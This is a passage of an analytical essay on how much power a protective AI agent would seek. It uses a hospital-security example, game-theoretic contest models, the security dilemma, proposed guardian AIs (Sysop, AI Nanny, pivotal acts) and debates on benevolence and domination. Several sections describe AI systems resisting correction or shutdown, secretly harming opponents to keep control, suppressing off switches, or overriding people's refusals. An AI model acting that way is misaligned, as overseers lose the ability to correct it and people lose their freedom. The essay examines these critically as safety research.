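Offenders can also choose how strong to become. Suppose they would gain as much from the 100 violations as the protector would lose, and both sides must give up the same amount for each unit of power. If the protector has 16 units, the offenders' best response is to acquire 24. The protector then wants about 25, and both sides settle at 25. The protector now has nine more units, but its success rate has fallen from 80 per cent to 50. Garfinkel and Skaperdas get the same result for two equal sides that fight over a prize worth 100. Each side spends 25, so together they use up half the value of the prize.

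If criminals have less to gain, this race does not have to start. When all 100 violations together are worth only 25 to them, their best response to the protector's 16 units is 4, and neither side has a reason to change. If better backups halved the criminals' gain, the protector would settle at about 9.9 units and the criminals at about 1.2. The protector would then stop 89 per cent of attacks with less than two-thirds of its earlier power. These figures do not count the reduction in damage from each successful attack.

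### Why the modest might have to expand

In these examples the protector knows how strong its opponents are. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that people who live without a government and can't trust one another have a reason to keep expanding. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are close to equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others.
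2. Anyone who has something worth taking can therefore expect others to come for it.
3. Nobody knows who will attack, so the safest course is "anticipation". This means mastering as many other people as possible until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger.
4. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they couldn't survive for long if they only defended themselves.

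So the modest have to expand too. Hobbes thought that this ought to be allowed, because they need it to survive.

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) models the argument as a game in which two players each decide whether to attack, without knowing how much an attack would cost the other. For illustration, suppose that this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A player who attacks a peaceful opponent gains 1, and a player who stays peaceful against an attacker loses 12. Anyone with a cost below 1 attacks regardless, which is 10 per cent of players. Because of the risk of meeting one of them, anyone with a cost below 2.1 also does better by attacking, which raises the share of attackers to 21 per cent. That increases the risk for everyone else, so the share rises to 33 per cent, then 46 per cent, and eventually 100 per cent.

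If the loss from staying peaceful against an attacker is 6 instead of 12, the spiral stops at 20 per cent, because people who can survive a first blow have less need to strike first. Baliga and Sjöström also show that exchanging messages can almost eliminate the fighting if natural aggressors are rare enough.

Scholars disagree about how much Hobbes's argument depends on those aggressors. On one reading, attacking is everyone's best choice whatever others do. On another, everyone would prefer peace if they could be sure of it, which makes peace a possible outcome, so Hobbes hasn't shown that war must follow. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) argues that distrust can lead to war even with no natural aggressors, if people care about how much they have compared with others. A protective agent may act as if it valued its relative position for its own sake, even if it doesn't, because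 its relative power determines whether it wins a contest.

Hobbes's argument matters to a designer because it widens the set of actors whose power counts as a threat. In the model, *q* is the power of actual offenders, but Hobbes's anticipator worries about anyone strong enough to be dangerous, whatever they intend now. If the hospital agent reasoned this way, it would have to count the internet provider, the companies that write the hospitals' software, and the health authority, which can switch the agent off. An agent that only wanted to match ransomware gangs could stop at 25 units, but one that wanted nobody to be able to endanger the hospitals would have to become stronger than all of these organizations.

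Hobbes's own work also limits the argument. He thought that as long as people keep an unlimited right to defend themselves, nobody can be secure, "how strong or wise soever he be". Expansion is therefore a poor route to safety, and his remedy was for people to give up that right together, under a common power that could enforce the agreement. Hospitals already live under such a power. Their police may be unable to reach a ransomware gang, but they can reach the software companies, so the agent can report a careless company to the authorities and has no Hobbesian reason to take control of it.

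### When protection alarms other people

Governments have no authority above them, and their preparations for defence often frighten their neighbours. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Window bars make a home safer without threatening anyone but burglars, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also cut off the trade of any country that depended on the sea.

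The dilemma is worse for a state that protects others. After the First World War, France promised to defend its allies in Eastern Europe, which it could do only by attacking Germany. An army capable of that could also have threatened Germany. Jervis calls the example largely hypothetical, because France didn't intend to honour the commitment once Germany became strong. But the hospital agent does face this difficulty, because if it could disable criminals' computers anywhere in the world to save a hospital, it could disable anyone else's too.

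Jervis also observes that more power usually brings more commitments, which require still more power. The British politician Arthur Balfour complained that whenever he discussed the defence of India, there was "a new sphere which we have got to guard". The spheres were supposed to protect the gateways of India, which kept getting further from India. Similarly, an agent that gains access to a supplier's network to protect hospitals could then have to protect the supplier, and then the supplier's own suppliers. In the raffle model, if each unit of power brought ten new threats, the protector would want about 41 units instead of 16. The growth stops because each additional threat adds less to the power worth having.

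A protector that doesn't understand the dilemma may treat objections as evidence of guilt. In a 1949 hearing on the North Atlantic Treaty, a US senator compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and the Secretary of State agreed. By that reasoning, a country that objects to the treaty must be planning an attack. The hospital agent may make the same mistake with a billing firm that refuses to share its logs. If the agent reads the refusal as a sign that the firm is hiding something, it will count the firm among the offenders and want more power to deal with it.

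The opposite mistake is also dangerous. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s were so anxious not to provoke an insecure Germany that they misread Hitler, who wanted conquest.

### Telling defence from offence

The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether people can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the contest function in which one side's power counts for more. With the narrow goal and an offender of power 4, suppose each unit of defence is worth four units of attack. The protector then wants only 9 units of power and stops 90 per cent of violations. If each unit of attack is instead worth four of defence, the protector wants 24 units and stops 60 per cent. When defence has the advantage, then, the protector gets more protection from less power. Others can also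 protect themselves without starting a race, because they can restore their position by adding less power than their rival did.

States are in the most danger when attack has the advantage over defence and the two look the same. Even states that want peace then buy the weapons an aggressor would buy, and they have a reason to strike first. If attack and defence look different, peaceful states can recognise one another, get a warning when another state starts preparing to attack, and agree to ban the weapons that attackers need. A state may still be in danger if attack has the advantage, but its neighbours have less reason to misunderstand it.

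Jervis's main test for a defensive weapon is whether it can keep others out of one's territory without being able to enter theirs. Fortifications pass because they can't move. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder to supply an invasion in either direction. Mobile heavy guns are more useful to an attacker because they can destroy fortifications. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

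The test doesn't always give a clear answer. In 1973 Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel. Hitler built a line of forts in the west, and his foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to change their policies once they saw that France could no longer enter Germany. But many cases are clear enough to be useful. At the Washington naval conference, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, while the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense".

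That would be a good standard for the hospital agent. Offline backups and a firewall that works only on a hospital's own connection meet it, but a tool that disables distant laptops doesn't. Administrator rights are harder to classify, because the agent can use them to restore a hospital's records or to lock the hospital out of them. The authority can make these rights more defensive by letting the agent restore files without approval but requiring a hospital employee to approve any change to access. Inspection would also help. Jervis notes that it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers, although it can't guarantee good intentions in the future.

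### What the model leaves out

The raffle model has only one protector and one offender. In reality, the hospitals have their own technicians, and there are also police and security firms. If these allies work well with the agent, their power counts towards the total worth having. With the narrow goal, that total is 16 units, so the agent wants only 6 more if its allies already have 10, and none if they have 16.

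How much power the agent wants depends on whether it trusts its allies. Jervis notes that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other built more arms. An agent that regarded its allies as possible enemies would instead add their 10 units to the offender's 4, and would then want about 23 units of its own. Several protective agents could get into a race for power this way even if they all had the same goal. Agents that cooperate face a milder problem, since each may leave the work to the others and they may end up with less protection than any of them wants.

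The model also leaves out the harm that the protector's power does to other people. Suppose each unit costs the agent 1 and does 3 worth of harm to everyone else, through lost privacy, false alarms and systems that go offline. The total is then 4 per unit, so only 6 units are worth having, but an agent that counts only its own expenses will still want 16. The authority could correct this by charging the agent for the harm, if it could measure it. Domination is harder to charge for, because it depends less on how many units the agent has than on whether anyone can still check the agent.

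## Guardian machines that have been proposed, and the power each would need

The hospital agent has reason to acquire only limited power, because its goal covers one kind of crime against forty victims. Since the 1940s, writers have imagined machines that protect everybody, and some have seriously proposed building one. Such a guardian would need far more power, because it would have to be able to stop anyone on Earth, including people who don't want a guardian.

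### Asimov's robots, with and without a duty to protect

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in a 1942 story. The First Law says that a robot may not injure a human being, which is a side constraint, or let one come to harm "through inaction", which gives the robot a protective goal. The Second Law requires robots to obey people and the Third requires them to protect themselves, but each gives way to the laws above it. A robot would therefore have to refuse an order to stop protecting someone, and even an order to shut down if it expected people to come to harm without it.

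In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the makers remove the inaction clause. People on an asteroid station work near radiation that they can tolerate for a while but that quickly destroys robots. Earlier robots kept trying to rescue them, so the makers supply new ones that may not injure anyone but may let harm happen. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin sees a gap in the shortened law. A robot could release a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, so releasing it would not count as injuring the person. The robot could then let the weight fall, because the law no longer forbids inaction.

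A designer can close this gap by requiring the agent to prevent harm from its own earlier acts, without bringing back a general duty to protect. The hospital agent would then have to reconnect a ward's machines if it had endangered patients by disconnecting them, but it wouldn't have to look for dangers it didn't cause.

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) takes place in 2052, when four supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy. They have begun to make errors, some of which hurt members of a society that opposes them. The World Co-ordinator suspects that the society is disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. The Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole and believe humanity needs them, so they slightly harm selected opponents to stay in control. They keep this secret so that people won't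 resist.

The Machines already run the economy, so they don't have to fight anyone for their position. The problem starts when they come to see themselves as indispensable, because they then treat every threat to themselves as a threat to the people they protect. Their wider goal also weakens the original constraint against harming individuals, since they now injure some people for the sake of humanity.

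The guardians in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) have an even wider directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They are small black robots called humanoids, who arrive in a town offering free services and soon replace the police and the bank tellers. To protect people from themselves, they forbid anything risky and make those who resist happy by lobotomising them. Their inventor, Sledge, built them to be proof against human misuse after his discovery led to a war that destroyed his planet. He later tries to stop them but can't, because the safeguards against misuse also prevent anyone from correcting them.

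These stories describe the design problem well, though they are not evidence about how real machines would behave. The later proposals try to give a guardian enough power without ending up with humanoids.

### An operating system for the Solar System

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning that AI could kill everyone, imagined a protective AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He called it a "Sysop", short for system operator. This superintelligent AI would serve as the underlying operating system for all the matter in the Solar System and would step in whenever someone tried to attack others or to create and abuse another mind. His idea of friendly AI behaviour was broader, and one of his short summaries of it included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

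Yudkowsky argued for a single guardian by considering a world of many superintelligences, each running its own community:

- If attack is stronger than defence, somebody will eventually build an aggressor, which will take over everyone without perfect defences. For illustration, if each new superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, there would be about a 95 per cent chance of at least one among 300.
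- If defence is stronger, a ruler could create and torture trillions of minds behind defences that no rescuer could break.

The security dilemma between states eases when defence is easier than attack. That doesn't reduce the power the Sysop needs, because it also has to protect people from whoever controls the place where they live. A guardian with that goal must be able to get past any defence.

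The Sysop would also need to know what every computer was doing. Yudkowsky expected it to stay on Earth even if the only people left there were those who rejected new technology, partly to stop anyone from creating an AI on a home computer and tormenting it. He thought most people would hardly notice it. In his example, people could do anything with the matter they owned, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

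The main limit was respect for each person's will. People could upload their minds to computers and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or stay as they were. Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to build in the Sysop arrangement. A friendly AI would choose it only if it predicted good results. He listed objections, including that no single entity can be trusted with power and that it is unsafe to depend on a single system. If any of these were true, he wrote, a friendly AI would leave room for several independent civilisations.

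He doubted that power would corrupt an AI, because the human tendency to abuse power comes from evolution. If only humans are corruptible, he saw no good reason for a friendly AI not to gain as much power as it could, as fast as possible. But even an incorruptible Sysop could have a slightly mistaken idea of coercion, and it would enforce that idea everywhere. It would also judge whether the objections to its own power were sound.

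### A nanny for 200 years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought nobody had any idea how to build Yudkowsky's superintelligence. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a less intelligent guardian to keep order while people worked on the problem. The guardian would hold back dangerous uses of AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and delay the Singularity, a point at which technology driven by machine intelligence transforms the world in ways people can't predict.

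Goertzel argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, and that it lets people do more damage with less money and skill. He also argues that human institutions are becoming less able to notice and prevent such dangers. In his view, a permanent ban would be undesirable, and a Nanny should be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity.

The Nanny would still be extremely powerful. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a huge number of robots, and connect to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Goertzel gave it several limits:

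- It must not change its goals or rapidly change its own intelligence.
- It must not do anything with a result that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
- It must listen to thoughtful people who say it has misunderstood its goals.
- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Another of its goals could undermine these limits. The Nanny must prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. That might include a better off switch for AI, or the research needed to build the Nanny's successor. Unlike a human nanny, who leaves when the children grow up, the Nanny would pass control to something more intelligent. Goertzel suggested launching it again if people still hadn't solved the hard problems after 200 years. The later *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*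 (2012) also considers a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

Goertzel replied to many objections. When asked what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake, he replied "Oops". The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that this applies to AIs competing with rough equals, while the Nanny would have no equals and would aim to keep it that way. This answer assumes that the Nanny already has power and will defend it, so it doesn't show that a Nanny would have no interest in power.

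He accepted that the plan needed either more cooperation among powerful governments than exists today, or one party to install the Nanny without asking anyone else. He found the idea "odious", but thought the same of government, which he considered necessary.

*Nanny AI*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that building a safe Nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel may be right that the Nanny avoids one of these problems, since it doesn't have to keep its goals intact while it redesigns itself. But it would control the world's robots, so its original goals would still have to be right.

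Another critic, Özkural (2014), rejects this kind of guardian on political grounds in *Godseed*, calling an AI dictatorship under United Nations control neither plausible nor desirable. He argues that most communities want decentralised, democratic government, and that a ban on AI research would in effect ban computer science. He also considers the danger from badly programmed AI very improbable, but someone who takes that danger seriously could still share his political objection.

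### A world that might need one authority

The Sysop and the Nanny would both be singletons, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain. A world government could also be a singleton, and it could leave people free to organise most of their lives.

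A singleton need not have a protective goal, but a guardian of the whole world has a reason to become one, because it has to treat anyone strong enough to defeat it as a danger. Hobbes described the same reasoning in people who subdue others first for their own safety.

Bostrom later described conditions in which the world might need much stronger control. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world left its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments have little ability to prevent crimes, global governance is weak, and people have many different motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the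 hypothesis is true.

If it is true, stabilising the world would require much more preventive policing and global governance. Suppose ordinary people could make nuclear weapons at home, and one person in a million would use them. In a population of 8 billion, that is 8,000 people, so police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. Arrests after an attack would come too late, so police would need to detect preparations anywhere in the world. Watching billions of people would probably require AI, and the problem of false alarms described earlier would occur on an enormous scale.

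The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns about relying too much on governance. The disagreement matters because the policing would be hard to end. The danger would last as long as people could use the technology, so a government that set up the system too early might never find a time when dismantling it seemed safe.

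### Stopping every other AI project

A guardian might not have to rule the world if it could remove the main danger with a single large act, called a pivotal act. In discussions of AI, this usually means that the first developers of a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with at least broadly human-level abilities) would use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one.

Yudkowsky's example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI. He argues that no weak act would be enough, because an AGI that was safe because it was weak couldn't prevent every other project in the world from causing a catastrophe a year later. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, quotes this argument in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) and agrees with it, but concludes that no single group should attempt an act like burning all GPUs.

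In an earlier post, Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, sets out an argument he has heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If one group builds a safe AGI and other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

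Critch accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because the group doesn't have to do everything itself. The group could show influential outsiders what its technology can do, even before it has AGI, and help them regulate the technology.

His main objection is that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The lab has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other organisations stop cooperating with it, and its own staff begin to suspect colleagues who seem too conventional. Once the lab has a powerful system, it feels pressure to act before rivals can stop it. When employees change jobs, rivals learn about the plan and fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. The lab's chief executive has reason to worry too, since an employee willing to violate other companies' boundaries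 might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the lab.

Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AGI developers planning this. He suggests that several states and companies could instead make the internet more secure and install pulse devices in their own jurisdictions. He calls this a pivotal process and thinks it would be safer because it could happen gradually and no single group would impose it.

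Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Dividing the work among many states doesn't reduce the total surveillance or force required, but it does let one state refuse to use its part if another abuses the system.

Others replied to Critch that the alternative might be worse. One commenter pointed out that people who favour pivotal acts believe most organisations don't share their fear of AI. Telling them that prevention is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't persuade it to act. The commenter thought these people were more pessimistic than Critch about institutions, rather than guilty of a fallacy.

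That pessimism matters because the same pivotal-act project can reduce a high risk of catastrophe but increase a lower one. Suppose a project has a 30 per cent chance of preventing catastrophe, but if it fails, the racing it caused adds 20 percentage points to the risk. The project would lower an 80 per cent risk to 70 per cent, but raise a 40 per cent risk to 42 per cent. These invented figures leave out the harm done by the act itself and the chance that the lab's own AGI is misaligned, which Critch also worries about.

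Another commenter suggested that a safe AI could protect people with less force. It could produce vaccines against new viruses, help rivals reach agreements, and shut down only those AIs that actively tried to harm many people. Its use of force would be defensive rather than preventive. Its weakness, acknowledged in the comments, is that less cautious projects might outgrow it.

| Proposal | Harm to prevent | Scope | Power needed | Exit condition |
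|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop (Yudkowsky) | Attacks on others, creation and abuse of captive minds | The Solar System, later all of human space | Control over what anyone can do with matter and computers | No date; the AI could judge another arrangement better |
| AI Nanny (Goertzel) | Dangerous technology, disease, scarcity | Earth | Superhuman intelligence, worldwide surveillance, a huge robot workforce | Handover to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, with a possible relaunch |
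| Preventive policing (Bostrom) | Devastation of civilisation | Everyone who could use the dangerous technology | Much stronger policing and global governance | None while the danger lasts |
| Pivotal act | Unsafe AGI | Every other AGI project | Ability to disable all rivals | The act itself, if its effects last |
| Pivotal process (Critch) | Unsafe AGI | Any computer that might run a rogue AI | Detection and shutdown, divided among states and companies | None stated |

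Destroying the chips in a pivotal act would not end the guardian's work, because factories can make more. The lab would have to destroy the factories too and watch for new ones, or be ready to repeat the act whenever a rival recovered. Either way, the pivotal act, which appears to have the simplest exit, would make the lab a permanent guardian. Goertzel, by contrast, gave his Nanny a 200-year limit.

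## Judging whether benevolence makes power-seeking more likely

Yudkowsky and Goertzel were willing to give a guardian enormous power partly because they expected it to have good goals. Good goals might also affect how much power an agent tries to get. An agent can have a protective goal without being benevolent, which means caring about people's good for its own sake. The hospital agent could guard forty networks without caring about the patients, much as a spam filter guards an inbox. An agent that did care about them might seek more power, though its designers may hope it would seek less.

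### Why almost any goal makes power useful

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. All five are useful both to an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi and to one that wants to keep hospitals running.

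An agent with a limited goal may still seek vast resources. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares about only one planet but could use resources from the rest of the universe to build ever stronger defences around it. Even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check that it had really made 32. Both cases assume that the agent can get extra resources with almost no effort. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't expand easily or that have rivals of similar strength.

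Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers the second claim from the first. Thorstad replies that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. The third claim requires a further assumption, that the agent cares so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's disempowerment to gain power. A benevolent agent seems unlikely to accept that.

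Thorstad tested a related worry on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a language model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about the hospital agent, whose plans would mostly consist of contracts that are each reasonable on their own.

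Thorstad also criticises mathematical arguments that most possible goals favour power. He points out that he values helping an old lady across the street over robbing her, and that this isn't luck. We therefore can't infer much about which goals a trained agent will have from how many bad goals are possible. This objection matters less for a protective agent, because its designers chose the goal and can work out directly whether power would serve it.

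### The case that benevolence raises the incentive

Four arguments suggest that a benevolent agent would seek more power, or end up with more:

1. Harm never stops, so a benevolent agent always has a reason to become more capable.
2. It can justify each gain in power by pointing to someone it would help.
3. People trust it, so they give it power.
4. If it gives up power, it seems to abandon the people it was protecting.

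Whether an agent ever stops seeking power depends on how it measures success. Tarsney contrasts easily pleased agents, which find most outcomes nearly perfect and mainly want the power to prevent a few terrible ones, with agents that are hard to please, which want the power to bring about the few outcomes they consider good. An agent that wants no hospital ever to suffer an attack is very hard to please. One that wants every hospital to recover within a day could be satisfied fairly soon, although it might still behave like the paperclip maker and keep trying to become more certain that it had succeeded.

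Having a good reason for each step that increases its power doesn't necessarily make an agent look for more such steps, but it does make the steps harder to stop. An official can look for a hidden motive when a greedy company asks for a supplier's logs, but a benevolent agent making the same request may not have one, and the official may be right to approve it. After fifty such approvals, the agent may have far more power than anyone would have granted it at once.

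Trust brings an agent power whether or not it wants any, and a selfish agent that appears kind gains just as much as a benevolent one. Trusting the agent is also no reason to trust the people who control it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that people in control of a very powerful aligned AI would have an unparalleled concentration of power, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with it. An agent with no ambitions could therefore still make a health minister who controls it dangerously powerful.

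The strongest of the four arguments is that power is difficult to give up. Suppose the hospital agent now guards two hundred hospitals, and the authority wants a second supplier to take over half of them. Criminals attack that half fifty times a year. The agent expects to stop 80 per cent of the attacks and the new supplier 70 per cent, so it predicts that the handover will let five more attacks succeed each year. Even if the prediction is correct, the authority may be right to go ahead, because having two suppliers lets it dismiss either one. But an agent that counts only patients harmed will consider the five extra successful attacks and overlook that benefit.

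An agent may also be wrong about how much people need it. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), which proposes an engineered worldview for AI agents, describes an AI's belief that its own shutdown would harm humanity as "the judgment most exposed to self-serving bias". Under that proposal, the AI accepts legitimate human decisions about its operation, including shutdown, and by default also accepts decisions whose legitimacy is unclear. This default is useful because it doesn't require the agent to agree with the decision.

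### The case that benevolence lowers it

Four arguments point the other way:

1. A benevolent agent values people's freedom, so it won't want to control them.
2. It counts the harm that its own power may do.
3. It doubts its own judgment, so it wants others to be able to overrule it.
4. It welcomes correction, because correction helps it do good.

*Misalignment or misuse?* describes a simple version of this case, in which an AI that shares human goals, such as saving people from harm, would not disempower humanity because doing so would conflict with those goals. But the conflict arises only if the AI counts humans' loss of control as a harm. Williamson's humanoids took control because they wanted to save people from harm.

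Valuing freedom helps only if the agent doesn't trade it away too easily. An agent that treats freedom as one good among many may override a director's refusal today so that a hundred patients are free to go home next week. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which discusses AI designed to promote human flourishing, asks when such a system may resist what a user wants for the sake of their long-term good, and who has standing to define that good. *A testable framework for AI alignment* sets a firmer rule that the AI may offer help but may not impose it on a competent person who gives an informed refusal, even to save their life. Because this rule is a side constraint, it would restrain even an agent that wasn't benevolent.

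Counting the harm that power does limits power-seeking more dependably. In the contest model, an agent that counted the harm to others wanted 6 units of power instead of 16. This works less well for harms that are hard to notice. A false alarm that closes a ward is obvious the same day, but the loss of a hospital's own technicians may not matter until the agent fails years later.

Self-doubt also won't always lead a benevolent agent to defer to people. D'Alessandro lists four things people would need to be confident about before trusting an AI's morality: that its rules are correct, that training gave it those rules, that it can apply them, and that it can approximate them when it can't apply them directly. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being true and the four are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 81 per cent. A benevolent agent could apply the same reasoning to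 itself. But if it thinks it is right 81 per cent of the time and the hospital director only 60 per cent, self-doubt gives it no reason to defer when they disagree. It needs another reason, such as the risk of an irreversible mistake. D'Alessandro argues similarly that AI design should put safety before morality, because people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse extinction.

Whether the agent welcomes correction depends on what is being corrected. If a technician finds an error in its virus detector, the agent gains by letting her fix it. If the authority wants it to care less about preventing attacks and more about keeping hospitals independent, the agent will expect more attacks to succeed after the change, so the correction is harmful by its present values. Bostrom argues that agents generally have this kind of reason to keep their goals. A kind agent may have as much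 reason to resist as a selfish one. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals because other people want it to.

### Whether a kindly master still dominates

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people can have a complaint even if the agent never misuses its power. In the republican tradition he defends, freedom means not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other" (Pettit 2024, *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*).

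Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will, so you can go where you like only because the doorkeeper lets you. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traces the idea to the Romans, who pictured a slave with a kind and gentle master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives a modern example. An employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but allows it at election time, so the worker speaks with permission rather than freely.

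Pettit's test is whether people have enough security in their basic liberties, such as speaking and managing their own affairs, to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This doesn't require complete protection from everyone else's power. Social norms can provide some of the security, and trivial penalties may not matter. Suppose the agent decides how soon a laboratory can reconnect after an attack. If the laboratory's director has good reason to tone down her complaints about the agent in case it makes her wait, the arrangement fails the test, even if the agent has never punished anyone.

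The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more basic complaint is about subordination, or ranking beneath another person in a social hierarchy. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can stand in this relation. A program therefore couldn't be the director's superior, but the officials who run it could. On that view, a designer should worry more about who gives the agent orders than about the agent's power.

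*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's idea to superintelligent AI. Sparrow argues that even if such an AI were friendly, people would be like the pets of a kind owner. People under another's power are free only if they can challenge that power and ultimately remove it. They couldn't do this to a superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to limit it. Freedom would require an AI that *could not* act against people's interests even if it wanted to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one, and adds that making its motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent.

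Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that some domination may be worth having. Luck points out that, by Sparrow's reasoning, nobody should want a perfectly good God to exist either. Luck then compares two futures in which humanity grows decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. In the first, a friendly AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck considers the second future better, although its people are less free, and concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom, which leaves room for a dominator that interferes only when interfering is right.

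Parents have the power to dominate their children, and few people think they should lose it. Luck acknowledges that adults are less vulnerable than children, and uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable. Luck also thinks that preventing harm isn't always reason enough to interfere. Outsiders should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

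Luck's example is convincing because Luck stipulates that the AI interferes for the right reasons. People living under such an AI would have to trust that it did, and Luck isn't especially confident that a real one would deserve that trust. Most protection doesn't require so much trust. A hospital can depend on the agent every night and still keep its own administrator password, a trained technician and the right to cancel. The protection can justify that much dependence, but that doesn't mean the hospital should accept an arrangement it can't leave.

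The dispute also affects how an agent behaves. An agent that accepts Pettit's view has a reason to turn down unchecked power, even when every hospital offers it willingly. An agent that accepts Luck's view has to decide whether it is the right kind of dominator, and a benevolent agent may well think it is.

### Benevolent aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an even harder case, which D'Alessandro uses in discussing AI. Aliens who are "benevolent and fairminded and farsighted" study humanity. They understand that human prejudices can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams asks whether people should help the aliens remove humanity.

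If morality consists only of impartial principles, and the aliens understand those principles and the facts better than we do, it is hard to find a moral reason to resist. Williams thinks people would be right to resist anyway, and suggests that something like loyalty to humanity is itself a moral reason. D'Alessandro thinks this view deserves some credence, and counts it as one of four reasons to put safety before moral alignment. A critic could object that people have used loyalty to their own group to excuse a great deal of cruelty. D'Alessandro's argument can still hold, because it requires only a reasonable chance that Williams is right.

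The aliens are dangerous because they care about everyone impartially, and their calculations happen to go against us. A hospital agent could similarly conclude, on a smaller scale, that patients would be safest if the region closed its ten weakest hospitals. The staff and neighbours of those hospitals would object, perhaps rightly. If the agent were sure of its calculations, it would then have a reason to acquire enough power to overcome their opposition, even though it cares about them.

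### Several values and many permitted steps

Thorstad's point that agents have several values applies differently when every step toward power is permitted. An agent's scruples against robbing a bank don't rule out a contract with a willing hospital. Values about the position it ends up in can still restrain it, if it considers where its steps are leading.

Suppose each new contract does 1 unit of good but leaves the region with fewer hospitals that can manage alone. The harm from this is zero for the first contract, 0.01 units for the second, 0.02 for the third, and so on. An agent that counts this harm stops at about a hundred contracts, when another would do as much harm as good. By then it has done 100 units of good and about 50 of harm. An agent that judges every contract as if it were the first keeps signing, and each hospital is glad to sign. At two hundred contracts it has done 200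 units of good and 199 of harm, so the harm cancels almost all of the benefit.

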